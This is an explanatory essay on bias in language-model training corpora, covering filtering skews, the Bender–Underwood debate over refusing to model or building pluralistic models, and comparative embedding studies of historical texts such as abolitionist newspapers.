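# Pluralistic datasets and models as responses to bias in language model training data

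## What kind of bias is meant, and what would more corpora and models do about it?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. It learns those estimates from a corpus, or collection of texts, and every corpus has more writing from some people, places and periods than from others. Researchers call this imbalance a bias. One response is to leave such text alone, and another is to build pluralistic datasets and models. This can mean several corpora and several models, or one model that keeps its sources apart, so that researchers can compare the perspectives in them. A perspective here is the pattern of beliefs, associations and style in the writing or judgments of an identifiable group, place or period. The literary historian Ted Underwood proposed the pluralistic response for research on history and culture in *Mapping the Latent Spaces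 of Culture* (2021).

### How a language model learns from a corpus

Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, give a simple example of what a model does. After the words "I was a bad student, I used to skip", it might give a high probability to "class", a low one to "rope" and almost none to "clamoring". To get the probability of a longer text, the model multiplies such estimates together, as Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, their paper on a large multilingual model, explain:

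p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token (a word or a piece of one), and the upright bar means "given".

The oldest language models got these probabilities by counting. If "class" came next in 60 of the 100 places where a corpus had the phrase "used to skip", its probability was 0.6. Counting fails for any sequence that isn't in the corpus, so current models use a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function that can also estimate probabilities for new sentences. These estimates still depend on frequency, because training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the words that came next in the corpus. A habit that most writers in the corpus share therefore becomes the model's default.

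This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, someone who wants a spam detector can fine-tune a general model that another company has pretrained, using a handful of emails marked as spam or not spam. Users can also prompt a model, which means putting an instruction or a few worked examples into its input without changing the model itself. Both methods build on what the model learned in pretraining, so the makeup of the pretraining corpus matters even to people who never see it.

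### What "bias" means here

The bias here is a skewed sample of perspectives. GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, is a well-known case. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* that over 93% of its training data was in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's people. Training on the whole internet would not have solved the problem, since only about half of humanity was online in 2021, and only about 29% of people in Africa.

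English text has its own skews. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of about 365 million English web pages, and traced 51.3% of a sample of its pages to servers in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India and three from Nigeria, though both countries have many tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide, because a Nigerian website may be hosted abroad, but foreign hosting would have to be very common to account for a gap that large. Dodge and colleagues also found a heavy skew towards recent text, estimating that 92% of the pages they could date came from 2011 to 2019.

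Whether a corpus is biased depends on what it is meant to represent. A collection of Victorian novels may be a very good sample of fiction from that period, but it is a poor sample of humanity. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), a taxonomy of data biases, separates representation bias, where social groups do not appear equally, from population bias, where the data do not match the target population.

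This kind of bias is different from factual error. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle is wrong for every reader, and a correction fixes it. But a corpus can be badly skewed even when every sentence in it is true. And a model that faithfully represents medical writing from 1850 will repeat a good deal of false medicine, as a historian of medicine would want it to.

Discriminatory decisions are a separate problem. Nicholas and Bhatia argue that institutions should never use large language models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about immigration status or healthcare, without oversight. A richer set of corpora does not address this concern, because it is about where institutions use a model. Scholars make a related distinction between representational harm, which concerns how a system portrays a group, and allocational harm, which concerns who gets a resource or an opportunity.

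Dodge and colleagues found an example of representational harm in a question-answering model whose pretraining used C4. When asked to choose between two ethnicities in thousands of made-up situations, the model tended to link "Jewish" with the favourable answer and "Arab" with the unfavourable one. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning Jewish people were positive, against 65.7% in paragraphs mentioning Arabs. This 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and disappeared in its Al Jazeera articles. Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused the model's behaviour, but the gap varied by source, and researchers could study such differences by keeping sources separate.

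Many skews in training data offend no one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on pluralist AI evaluation, describes bias as a cultural "accent" rather than only as a set of harmful associations. The comparison is useful because every corpus reflects where it came from, just as every speaker has an accent.

### How ordinary filtering adds to the skew

Raw web text is full of spam, menus and broken pages, so developers clean it before training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of common cleaning rules, found that three widely used filters, each applied alone, kept between 28% and 50% of a pool of crawled text. A reproduction of one popular full recipe kept 13%. Most of the crawl is therefore excluded based on someone's idea of clean text, and Le Scao and colleagues cite two cases where that idea worked against particular groups or favoured one country's views.

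One example is the block list used to build C4. C4's makers started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this step. The list had removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31% of the excluded pages fell into groups with largely sexual content, and the rest included pages on medicine, science, law and politics.

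The list also removed some varieties of English more than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated that it removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The software that sorted the pages had learned its categories from tweets and census data, so I trust the gap more than the exact rates.

By the same figures, African American English made up only about 0.1% of the pages before filtering, and the list made it even scarcer.

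Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, applied the same list to a newer crawl, looking at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, so the skew depends on whose vocabulary is on the list. Two linguistics students annotated a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text. However, two annotators are few, and the sample deliberately included extra cases where the automated systems disagreed.

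The other case is the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2 model, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The team wanted better text than Common Crawl offered, so they collected pages that users of Reddit, the discussion site, had linked to. They included a page if the link had earned at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval, which gave them slightly over 8 million documents. Karma is an easy and sensible test of what Reddit users like, but Reddit users are not representative of people in general.

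Le Scao and colleagues write that this practice leads to models that implicitly favour US-centric views, citing Johnson and colleagues, who had GPT-3 summarise texts with clear values from several countries. GPT-3 summarised part of Australia's firearms law as a warning about lost liberties, and a 2015 speech in which Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees as a case for limiting immigration. Other texts, including a Colombian Indigenous manifesto, kept their values. The test was exploratory, with three to five runs per text, and it covered GPT-3 as a whole. Reddit-linked pages were about 22% of that model's training mix, and nobody compared it with a version trained without them. The study therefore gives some reason to think that GPT-3 favoured US views, but very little reason to attribute this to Reddit in particular.

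Developers often train a separate program on a trusted corpus, then use it to select crawled pages that resemble that corpus. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, an open imitation of the Reddit-link corpus, tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

### Four responses and a worked example

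A researcher who knows that a corpus is skewed can do one of four things:

- refrain from modelling, which means deciding not to train or use a model because its data are biased;
- balance one corpus, by adding text from under-represented groups or giving their text more weight, and train one model on the result;
- train separate models, one for each perspective;
- train one model that knows the source of each text, by attaching a provenance label (a tag with the place, date or publisher) to every training document.

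An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that group A writes 95% of a corpus and group B writes 5%. In a certain context, A's writers use some word with probability 0.1, and B's writers use it with probability 0.7. A model that learns from the pooled corpus ends up with the average, weighted by how much each group wrote:

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13

The model's figure of 0.13 is correct for a page picked at random from this corpus. It describes group A fairly well but group B very poorly.

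Now suppose a developer balances the corpus so that each group supplies half of it:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4

The figure matches neither group's writing, since it is four times A's value of 0.1 and just over half of B's 0.7. Changing the weights does not help. If B's share of the corpus is w, the model's answer is 0.1 + 0.6w, which matches A only when w is 0 and B only when w is 1. Separate models can return 0.1 and 0.7, and so can a single model with provenance labels, depending on which label the user supplies. A researcher who refrains from modelling gets no figure.

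Balance and plurality are therefore different aims. Balancing a corpus means deciding how much each group should count towards a single answer. That makes sense for a tool such as a search engine, where one model has to serve a very wide public. Underwood notes that historians rarely need "one correctly balanced model", because they usually compare perspectives. In the example, they would be interested in the gap of 0.6 between the groups, which the pooled and balanced models both lose by averaging.

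Real models are less crude than this because the preceding words often hint at who is writing. Suppose they include a phrase that is ten times as common in B's writing as in A's. The odds that the writer belongs to B then rise from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of about 0.345, and a well-trained pooled model should raise its estimate for the word to about 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.345 = 0.31. A pooled model can therefore capture more of group B's usage than its average suggests, although its estimate here is still well below 0.7.

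The example also shows why filtering matters more for separate models than for a pooled one. If a block list removed 42% of B's pages and 6.2% of A's, B's share of the corpus would drop from 5% to about 3.2%, and the pooled estimate would fall only from 0.13 to 0.12. A separate model of B would lose 42% of its training data. If the word being predicted were on the list, filtering would remove every page containing it, and the model of B would give it a probability near zero instead of 0.7.

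Separate and labelled models also have practical drawbacks. A model of group B has only a twentieth of the text to learn from, so its estimates will be less reliable. Labelling requires knowing where each document came from, and Le Scao and colleagues observe that filtered web crawls usually lose this information. Dodge and colleagues had the same difficulty when they wanted to know whose writing the block list had removed. They considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to identify the writers, so they guessed at dialect instead.

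## Is bias a reason to refrain from modelling or a reason to model more?

Developers have collected web text much faster than anyone has described it, which is a large part of why researchers often can't say whose writing a model learned from. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "documentation debt" for what happens when nobody describes a corpus while collecting it and it becomes too big to describe later. Google fired two of the paper's authors, and the argument soon spread beyond computer science. In October 2021, three humanities scholars discussed the paper with two of its authors at a roundtable. The event led to *Parrots*, an issue of the journal Startwords, whose introduction recounts the discussion. Underwood wrote his essay for that roundtable.

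### The case against ever larger corpora

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large crawl of the web doesn't reflect how people in general see the world, because people drop out at every stage. Some are not online, and others leave sites that treat them badly. On Twitter, for instance, some people who had received death threats had their accounts suspended while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. Crawlers favour pages with many links, so they are likely to miss small communities, such as older bloggers who write about age discrimination. Even very popular sites can have narrow memberships. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men, and surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Filtering then narrows the sample again. A bigger crawl repeats these steps, so it adds few of the missing people.

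Bender and colleagues also doubt that developers can find every bias afterwards. An auditor has to know in advance which groups to ask about, and most of the audits they cite start from categories in US discrimination law. The software that scores a model's output can be biased too. One such tool gives higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mention marginalised groups. Social movements also keep changing how people talk, while a finished model keeps the language of its corpus. Bender and colleagues call this problem "value-lock".

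The remedies that Bender and colleagues propose are mostly about planning. Developers should budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can afford to document. They should choose what goes into a corpus, instead of taking everything and removing the worst of it later, and seek out communities that the web under-represents, perhaps by drawing on oral histories. Before building anything, they should consult the people whom the model could harm, estimate its financial cost and environmental impact, and hold a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a good network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person.

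"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks researchers to "carefully weigh these risks while pursuing this research direction", and urges the field to back away from ever larger models, not from language models in general. It considers whether this would hold back speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people. It suggests looking for other ways to improve speech recognition, and for ways to limit the harms if large models turn out to be necessary. Its strongest warning concerns systems that convincingly imitate people, which it calls a "bright line", but even there it asks for more study of the benefits and risks. A historian who trains a small model on a few thousand well-catalogued newspapers would be following much of the paper's advice.

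### The case for refusing

Klein defends refusal more directly in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, also from the roundtable. She asks whether these models are too big and too compromised for humanities scholars to accept. She has no definitive answer, but argues that refusing can be "a generative act" because it makes room for alternatives.

One of Klein's examples is Joy Buolamwini, who helped to audit software that guesses people's gender from photographs. The audit found high error rates for women, especially women with dark skin. Buolamwini called for a ban on facial recognition rather than better training data, because improved software would probably increase the policing of Black and brown people. Klein's other example is ml5.js, a machine-learning library for web programmers. Its team found racist language in the sample word model that its documentation relied on and removed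 it, even though this left the whole library unusable until they could train another model.

These cases support different conclusions. The ml5.js team stopped in order to build something better, which is consistent with calling for more models. But with facial recognition, better data could have made the system more dangerous, so people who respond to bias with more data have to account for cases where an accurate model is the problem.

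### Why comparison changes the answer

Underwood agrees that language models are dangerous. His argument for building more of them in historical research has four steps:

1. Language models represent cultural practices, such as styles and ways of organising a text.
2. Culture is specific to its time and place, so no model of it is free of omission and bias.
3. Historians usually compare perspectives, and few people expect them to represent the past with one balanced model.
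4. Researchers can measure differences in perspective by training separate models on different publications or periods.

He concludes that when research has this comparative purpose, biased data are "not usually a reason to refrain from modeling". Researchers should respond by building more corpora and training models with a wider range of biases. This conclusion applies only to comparative research, and "usually" allows for exceptions.

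Underwood disagrees most with Bender and colleagues over the claim about cultural practices. They hold that language has meaning because people intend to communicate something. A language model has no such intention, so they call it a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins sequences of words according to probability. Underwood replies that historians find meaning in many things that no single person intended, such as nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and political trends. He gives an example from CLIP, a neural network that links text to images. Artists could get cartoon-like pictures by adding "Unreal Engine" to a request, because many captions of video game screenshots on the web name the software that produced them. The phrase worked because of this captioning habit rather than the dictionary definition of "unreal".

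Underwood was interested in comparison before he wrote the essay. Post45's *Ted Underwood, Distant Horizons* (2019), a discussion of his book on literary history, explains what he calls perspectival modelling with the example of a spam filter. Someone trains a program to tell spam from ordinary email, then gives it messages from their old university and from their mother to see which are more like spam. A model has to be one-sided to be useful for this kind of comparison. Post45 reports that Underwood used the same method to measure how similar detective fiction and science fiction were from the perspective of either genre.

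Underwood qualifies his argument in several ways. Researchers need to know which practices a model represents, and which texts shape its response to a given prompt. A company that offers a single model to the whole public has a harder task, because it must satisfy many audiences without amplifying harmful biases or filtering out minority views. Universities may not be able to afford many models if each one needs thousands of specialised chips.

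The first version of Underwood's essay, posted before the roundtable, suggested lighter models as one way to avoid the cost. The published version adds the idea of keeping a model's knowledge of the world in a separate database, which researchers could edit fairly cheaply for each period or set of sources. Both versions also propose a single model that distinguishes many perspectives, an idea researchers have since tested.

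The compute needed to train extra models depends on whether researchers divide an existing corpus or collect new ones. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text. If researchers split a corpus into ten equal parts and train a model of the same size on each, every model needs about a tenth of the compute used for the whole corpus, so the total hardly changes. If they instead collect ten new corpora as large as the original, the total is ten times higher, and so are the emissions if the power comes from the same sources. Underwood's only argument about emissions is that renewable energy is a better thing to fight about than one another's carbon footprints.

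### One corpus for a whole language

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes to remedy bias by training on a corpus that accurately represents a language, including the varieties within it. It defines a variety as a population of texts that share a social background (dialect), a social setting (register), a period, or some combination of these. English and contemporary conversational Canadian French are both varieties. To sample a variety well, researchers need to identify the smaller varieties within it, so that they can draw texts from each one instead of taking whatever is easiest to collect.

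Grieve and colleagues expect more diverse training data to reduce two kinds of harm. A model trained only on American English may misinterpret British uses of "boot" and "underground", and so serve British users less well. Models may also repeat stereotypes about groups whose own writing is missing from the corpus, because those groups have had no chance to portray themselves. Both claims are plausible, but Grieve and colleagues base them on linguistic theory and do not train any models to test them.

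It is also hard to say what accurate representation would mean in practice. In the earlier example, group A used a word with probability 0.1 and group B with probability 0.7, and a corpus in proportion to what each group wrote gave 0.13. Suppose that B, which wrote only 5% of the text, makes up 30% of the speakers. A corpus in proportion to the number of speakers gives a figure more than twice as high:

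0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28

Grieve and colleagues define a variety as a population of texts, which points to 0.13. But they also want corpora to represent dialects "equitably", which seems to point to 0.28 or higher.

They accept that even a socially balanced corpus of English would contain racist writing, and that a model could reproduce it. They therefore suggest giving more weight to the language of disadvantaged groups, or of groups whose worldview society wishes to encourage. This weighting may suit a public chatbot, but not a historian of racism, who needs to know how common racist writing was.

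Grieve and colleagues are closer to Underwood than they first appear. Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women also count as a variety in their scheme, and the team recommends further training to adapt a general model to narrower varieties. A set of models, each trained on a carefully sampled corpus, would satisfy both sides. They differ over the single public model, for which Grieve's team has at least a partial solution.

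### Giving up on the unbiased corpus

In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) urge AI researchers to "abandon the chase" for a representative dataset. They argue that every choice of data carries a perspective and that some voices are permanently missing from the historical record. They want researchers to describe the perspectives in a corpus and note what is absent.

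They also favour smaller models with carefully chosen corpora. One of their examples is a model that Underwood and his collaborators are training from scratch on nineteenth-century English writing alone, so that they can run counterfactual experiments on the past. This partly answers Klein's objection, in an earlier essay, that the corpus of MacBERTh, a model for historical text, ran from 1450 to 1950, far longer than anything a historian would treat as one period. *The Impact of Language Models on the Humanities, and Vice-Versa* (Underwood 2025) likewise describes researchers who want to steer models towards a more flexible and contextual picture of written culture.

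Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, go further and propose changing the vocabulary. They argue that bias is deviation from a standard, so anyone who calls a model biased should name the standard. A law or a benchmark can supply one for a system that makes decisions about people, but there is usually no such standard for a model writing a story. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the word. They also discuss websites that require real names, where asking only whether the policy is biased leaves out what a real name is, who decides, and whether the site needs the policy at all.

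Murray-Rust and colleagues propose replacing "is this biased?" with "where is this spoken from?" They call the answer positionality, a term from feminist scholarship for the social position from which a person knows and speaks. A model's position builds up in layers: its corpus, its fine-tuning, a company's standing instructions, the application around it, and the conversation with the user. At each layer, they distinguish the makers' position, the behaviour the makers intended, and the behaviour that resulted. For example, the effect of C4's block list on African American English differed from what its makers intended.

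The layers are the most useful part of the proposal for comparing models. Two models trained on different corpora may give similar answers because the same company fine-tuned both. To find out what the corpora contribute, a researcher has to keep the other layers the same or leave them out.

The case for dropping the word "bias" is weaker in historical research than in creative writing, because a historical corpus is often meant to represent a particular body of writing and can be judged against it. If a corpus of Victorian fiction leaves out most of the cheap novels, describing the position of a model trained on it is honest, but it doesn't make the corpus representative.

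Murray-Rust and colleagues consider two other objections. The first is that they have taken a concept made by and for marginalised people and applied it to corporate products. They reply that they are using the concept to question the excessive trust people place in models. The second is that a model is not an accountable speaker. They reply that using the concept does not commit anyone to treating a model as a speaker.

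### Which premise does a critic deny?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that no corpus is free of bias. Bender and colleagues deny that language models have access to meaning, but this does little to weaken the case for comparing models trained on different corpora. A historian can treat a model as a statistical summary of a corpus, like a very elaborate word count, and compare two such summaries without believing that either model understands anything. The dispute about meaning matters more when people read a model's output, because they have to decide whether to treat it as evidence of how a group wrote or as a statement by someone who can be held responsible for it.

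A more damaging criticism is that a corpus may not represent the perspective it is labelled with. Bode's *Why You Can't Model Away Bias* (2020), which reviewed Underwood's book a year before his essay appeared, contrasts scholars who investigate a dataset's history before analysing it with those who think statistical analysis needs little or no such investigation. Teach Me Tonight's *Romance and Quantitative Literary Studies* (2023), a blog post about her review, describes one of the findings at issue. Using data from HathiTrust, a large digital library, Underwood had found that women's share of English-language fiction fell from around 50% of titles in the late nineteenth century to roughly 20% by 1970, then recovered to a little under half. Bode used romance fiction to rebut one of his claims.

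Libraries choose which books to keep, so a fall in the share of women among the authors on their shelves could come from a change in who was writing, a change in what libraries collected, or both. Training more models on the same library's books would not separate these explanations. Underwood later conceded part of this point by making it a condition that researchers know what their models represent, but Bode's criticism also implies that they should study the history of a collection before modelling it.

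### Does the argument cover harms from release?

Many of the harms in Bender and colleagues' paper arise when people read a system's output as though a person had meant it. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system mistranslated "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them". A historian who uses a model only to measure probabilities largely avoids this kind of harm, since nobody outside the project reads the model's output.

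Releasing a biased model creates further risks. Suppose a historian trains a model on racist pamphlets from the 1920s. Its strong bias makes it useful for research, but anyone else could use it to write new racist pamphlets. Bender and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3 produced text in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and they warn that extremists could fill recruitment forums with such text. They also cite evidence that people can extract personal information from a model's training data. The privacy risk is small for a corpus written by people who died long ago, but it could be serious for one made from recent forum posts.

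A call for a wider range of biases therefore increases the risk, because most people will find some of those biases repellent. Underwood's argument doesn't remove this danger, but it doesn't require anyone to release a model either. Researchers could keep the pamphlet model on a secure computer and publish only their measurements. HathiTrust similarly lets scholars analyse books in copyright inside its virtual environments, although Klein and colleagues report that this service will shut down at the end of 2026. But secrecy makes results harder for other scholars to check, and the model may still leak, since, as Underwood notes, "models are easy to distribute".

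### Does it cover communities that refuse?

The advice to create more corpora assumes that researchers may use the text. This is seldom a problem with Victorian novels, but living communities may object. Fan fiction writers often publish on the open web but expect privacy within a close-knit group, and researchers can copy their stories without their knowledge. Archives of social media posts about movements such as Black Lives Matter can also cause harm. Some communities set their own terms, as Te Hiku Media has done with a licence for its Māori language data.

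In such cases, Klein and colleagues argue, researchers should ask whose knowledge a model would represent, whether they have the authority to use it, and whether the work might lead to harm. If they lack authority and harm is possible, they should change course. This test gives less clear guidance when nobody can give permission and no harm is obvious, as with much writing by the dead. Even then, Klein and colleagues warn that generating new scenes of historical violence, such as slavery, raises the question of whether the researcher is complicit.

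Refusal also limits research, because later researchers can't use a model to learn about a group whose texts are missing from it. Separate models at least confine this loss to one group. If group B in the earlier example withheld its writing, the model of group A would still return 0.1, and the researcher could record that there was no model of B. A pooled model would drop from 0.13 to 0.1, and its answer would not show that anyone was missing. The historian Jessica Marie Johnson uses the database term "null value" for a space that scholars hold open for people whose stories they cannot recover. Researchers could mark a community's refusal in the same way and leave that community free to build its own model.

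## How do researchers compare perspectives by training one model per corpus?

Researchers have mostly tried Underwood's proposal with models that are much smaller than chatbots and record which words tend to appear together in a corpus. They choose corpora that differ by publisher, group or date, train the same kind of model on each one, and compare the same words' associations across the models. Then they check whether the differences are larger than chance or unequal amounts of text would produce. They leave each corpus's bias in because they want to measure it.

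### Measuring one association

A simple measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂[p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))]

Here p(w) is the share of text windows (short stretches of, say, ten words) that contain the word w, and p(w, c) is the share that contain both w and the word c. A score of 0 means that the two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, and each additional point means that they appear together twice as often relative to chance.

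Take two invented corpora of 1,000,000 windows each. In both of them, "liberty" occurs in 2,000 windows and "law" in 10,000. If the words had nothing to do with each other, they would share about 20 windows:

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 20

In corpus A, "liberty" and "law" share 80 windows where chance predicts 20, so the score is log₂(80/20) = 2. In corpus B they share only 10, so the score is log₂(10/20) = −1. A's writers connect liberty with law, while B's writers tend to discuss them separately. Pooling the corpora would hide this difference, because the words would share 90 windows where chance predicts 40, for a single score of about 1.17.

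To check the result, a researcher can randomly divide all 2,000,000 windows into two new groups. In about 95% of such random divisions, each group would contain between 36 and 54 of the 90 shared windows. A split of 80 to 10 is far outside that range. If the original corpora differ in size, the researcher gives the new groups those same sizes, so that any gap due to size alone also appears in the random divisions.

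Small corpora are a problem even with this check. With 10,000 windows in each corpus, the pair would appear 0.8 times on average in A and 0.1 times in B. There would be about a 40% chance that neither corpus contained it.

### From counts to word embeddings

A word embedding summarises all of a word's contexts at once. It is a vector, or list of numbers, and training adjusts it until it predicts the word's neighbours well. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

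cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

To get u · v, you multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A word's PMI scores can serve as a crude embedding. Suppose that "liberty" scores 2 with "law" and −1 with "prayer" in corpus A, which gives it the vector (2, −1), and that its vector in corpus B is (−1, 2). If "justice" has the vector (2, 0) in both, its cosine similarity with "liberty" is 0.89 in A and −0.45 in B. This comparison uses the other words around "liberty" and "justice", so it doesn't require counting how often the two occur together.

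This indirectness is useful because people often leave the obvious unsaid. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a simple count would suggest that nursing is a male job. But in the embeddings they studied, "nurse" was closer to "female" than to "male".

Embeddings from separate models are hard to compare directly because each training run produces its own axes. The third number in model A's vector for "liberty" has no particular relation to the third number in model B's. Researchers can instead compare cosine similarities within each model, rotate one model's vectors to align with the other's, or train a joint model whose vectors share the same axes.

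### Which newspapers changed the language of abolition?

*Abolitionist Networks* (Soni, Klein and Eisenstein, 2021) used a joint model to study which American newspapers from 1827 to 1865 first used a word in a new sense and which followed. The corpus had roughly 90,000 articles from abolitionist newspapers with Black and white editors, a women's suffrage newspaper and some general magazines. One to three people usually edited each newspaper and tightly controlled its contents, so it is reasonable to treat a newspaper as having a perspective.

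Underwood cites this study as an example of training multiple models, but strictly speaking it has one model with many adjustable parts. It divides the years into ten equal periods and builds each vector from a sum:

vector = base vector of the word + adjustment for the period + adjustment for that newspaper in that period

Training penalises large adjustments, so they stay near zero unless the text strongly supports them. For a small newspaper, the model can therefore rely on the whole corpus for most of the vocabulary and only has to learn where the newspaper's usage was different.

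To find out whether one newspaper led another in its use of a word, Soni and colleagues measured how similar the leader's earlier use was to the follower's later use, then divided this by the similarity between the follower's own earlier and later use. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, for instance, would give a lead score of 1.5. If an outside event such as the Civil War changed both newspapers' usage at the same time, the score would stay close to 1.

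Some newspapers in the corpus published early and others late, and some printed far more than others, so a long-running newspaper might look like a leader just because it came first. Soni and colleagues therefore made 100 shuffled versions of the corpus, swapping words at random between newspapers but keeping the amount of text per newspaper and period the same. They kept a lead only if its score beat 95% of the scores for the same lead in the shuffled versions. They also removed articles that shared a run of eight or more words with another article, because newspapers of the time constantly reprinted one another's articles.

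This left 435 cases in which one newspaper led another in changing how it used a word. As historians would expect, *The Liberator*, the best-known abolitionist newspaper, was the strongest leader, and the more moderate *National Anti-Slavery Standard* mostly followed. Other results were more surprising. "Justice" was at first close to words such as "judges", "trial" and "crime", but by the Civil War it was close to "liberty", "equality" and "oppression". *The Lily*, a women's suffrage newspaper, led this change, and its main follower was *The Liberator*.

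*The Lily* and *The Provincial Freeman*, both edited by women, often led other papers in word usage and seldom followed them. Mary Ann Shadd, who founded the *Freeman*, was probably the first Black woman to edit a newspaper in North America. The *Standard* picked up usages from her paper, which had a much smaller circulation.

These results are good evidence of the order in which newspapers changed their language, but weaker evidence of influence. Two newspapers could have adopted a new usage from speeches or from a third newspaper outside the corpus, one sooner than the other. Also, for each word and period, Soni and colleagues picked the pair of newspapers with the highest lead score and then tested that pair. A test with a 5% false positive rate for a pair chosen in advance will have a higher rate for a pair chosen because it scored highest, so the totals for each newspaper are more reliable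 than the result for any single word. The changes in meaning seem fairly robust, since about 90% of them were the same when the team used five or twenty periods instead of ten.

### Comparing groups inside one corpus

The sociologist Laura Nelson used embeddings differently in a study of life in the US South. Nelson (2021), in *Leveraging the Alignment between Machine Learning and Intersectionality*, trained a model on a single collection of first-person narratives, many of them by people who had escaped slavery or by their supporters. She then separated social groups by adding vectors. In a talk on the project, Nelson (2020) gave the sums, which use the vocabulary of the period:

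Black women = "negro" + "woman"

white women = "caucasian" + "woman"

She made vectors for social institutions in a similar way, for example by adding the vectors for "housework" and "children" to represent the domestic sphere. The cosine between a group's vector and an institution's vector shows how closely the two are associated in the narratives.

Nelson found that the groups differed mainly by race in how close they were to culture, and mainly by gender in how close they were to the domestic sphere. White people were closer to words about refinement and intellect, even though the collection over-represents opponents of slavery. Black women were closer to the economy than white women were. Black men were closer to the language of authority than white women were, although white women had real power over enslaved men. Nelson also read passages from the narratives to understand these patterns.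 Nelson's code page, *measuring intersectionality*, provides 40 further models for measuring the uncertainty, each trained on sentences drawn at random from the corpus, with replacement.

Unlike a comparison of separate corpora, this design shows how one mixed body of writing portrays Black women. Studying how Black women portrayed the world would require a model trained on their own writing. Of the 414 narratives counted in Nelson's talk, Black women wrote only 48 and white women 41, so the model's portrayal of Black women comes largely from what other people wrote about them. A separate model trained on the 48 narratives would be closer to Underwood's proposal, but it would probably have too little text to be reliable. It would also depend on accurate author labels, and one passage in the talk is by a white woman who posed as a Black woman in 1857.

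Adding vectors has a further drawback. Nelson's study draws on intersectionality, the theory that identities such as race and gender combine to produce distinct experiences. But the dot product of a sum is just the sum of the dot products:

("negro" + "woman") · x = "negro" · x + "woman" · x

The result for Black women is a race part plus a gender part, apart from the effect of dividing by the vectors' lengths. In the talk's example, the similarity to "dainty" was 0.40 for white women, 0.26 for Black women, 0.25 for white men and 0.11 for Black men, so the gap between white and Black is 0.14 for both women and men. Sums like these can show that Black women's position differs from that of white women or Black men, but they are poorly suited to finding anything specific to Black women.

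### Comparing how people sorted books

A perspective can also belong to the people who classify texts. In *Machine Learning and Human Perspective*, Underwood (2020) trained models of literary genre on sets of books that different people had categorised, from Edwardian advertisers to present-day librarians. Each model learned what the books chosen by one group of people had in common.

Suppose a model trained on the advertisers' choices correctly recognises 90% of the other books that advertisers put in the genre. If it also recognises 88% of the librarians' choices, the two groups had much the same idea of the genre. If it recognises only 65%, their ideas were further apart.

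Underwood found that science fiction was more stable across two centuries than fantasy. This was unexpected because science fiction had gone by several names, including "scientific romance", and the name changes had suggested a broken history. The result depends on the books as well as on people's judgments. An Edwardian advertiser could choose only from books that existed at the time, so two models may differ because people drew the boundaries of a genre differently or because authors had started writing different books.

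### Treating the same pattern as a defect

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied embeddings from a large corpus of Google News articles and wanted to remove the kind of associations that interest historians. They had the model complete analogies based on "she" and "he". Some results were harmless, such as "queen" and "king", but others paired "nurse" with "surgeon" and "sewing" with "carpentry". Ten people rated each of the top 150 analogies, and 19% of the analogies were gender stereotypes according to most of their raters.

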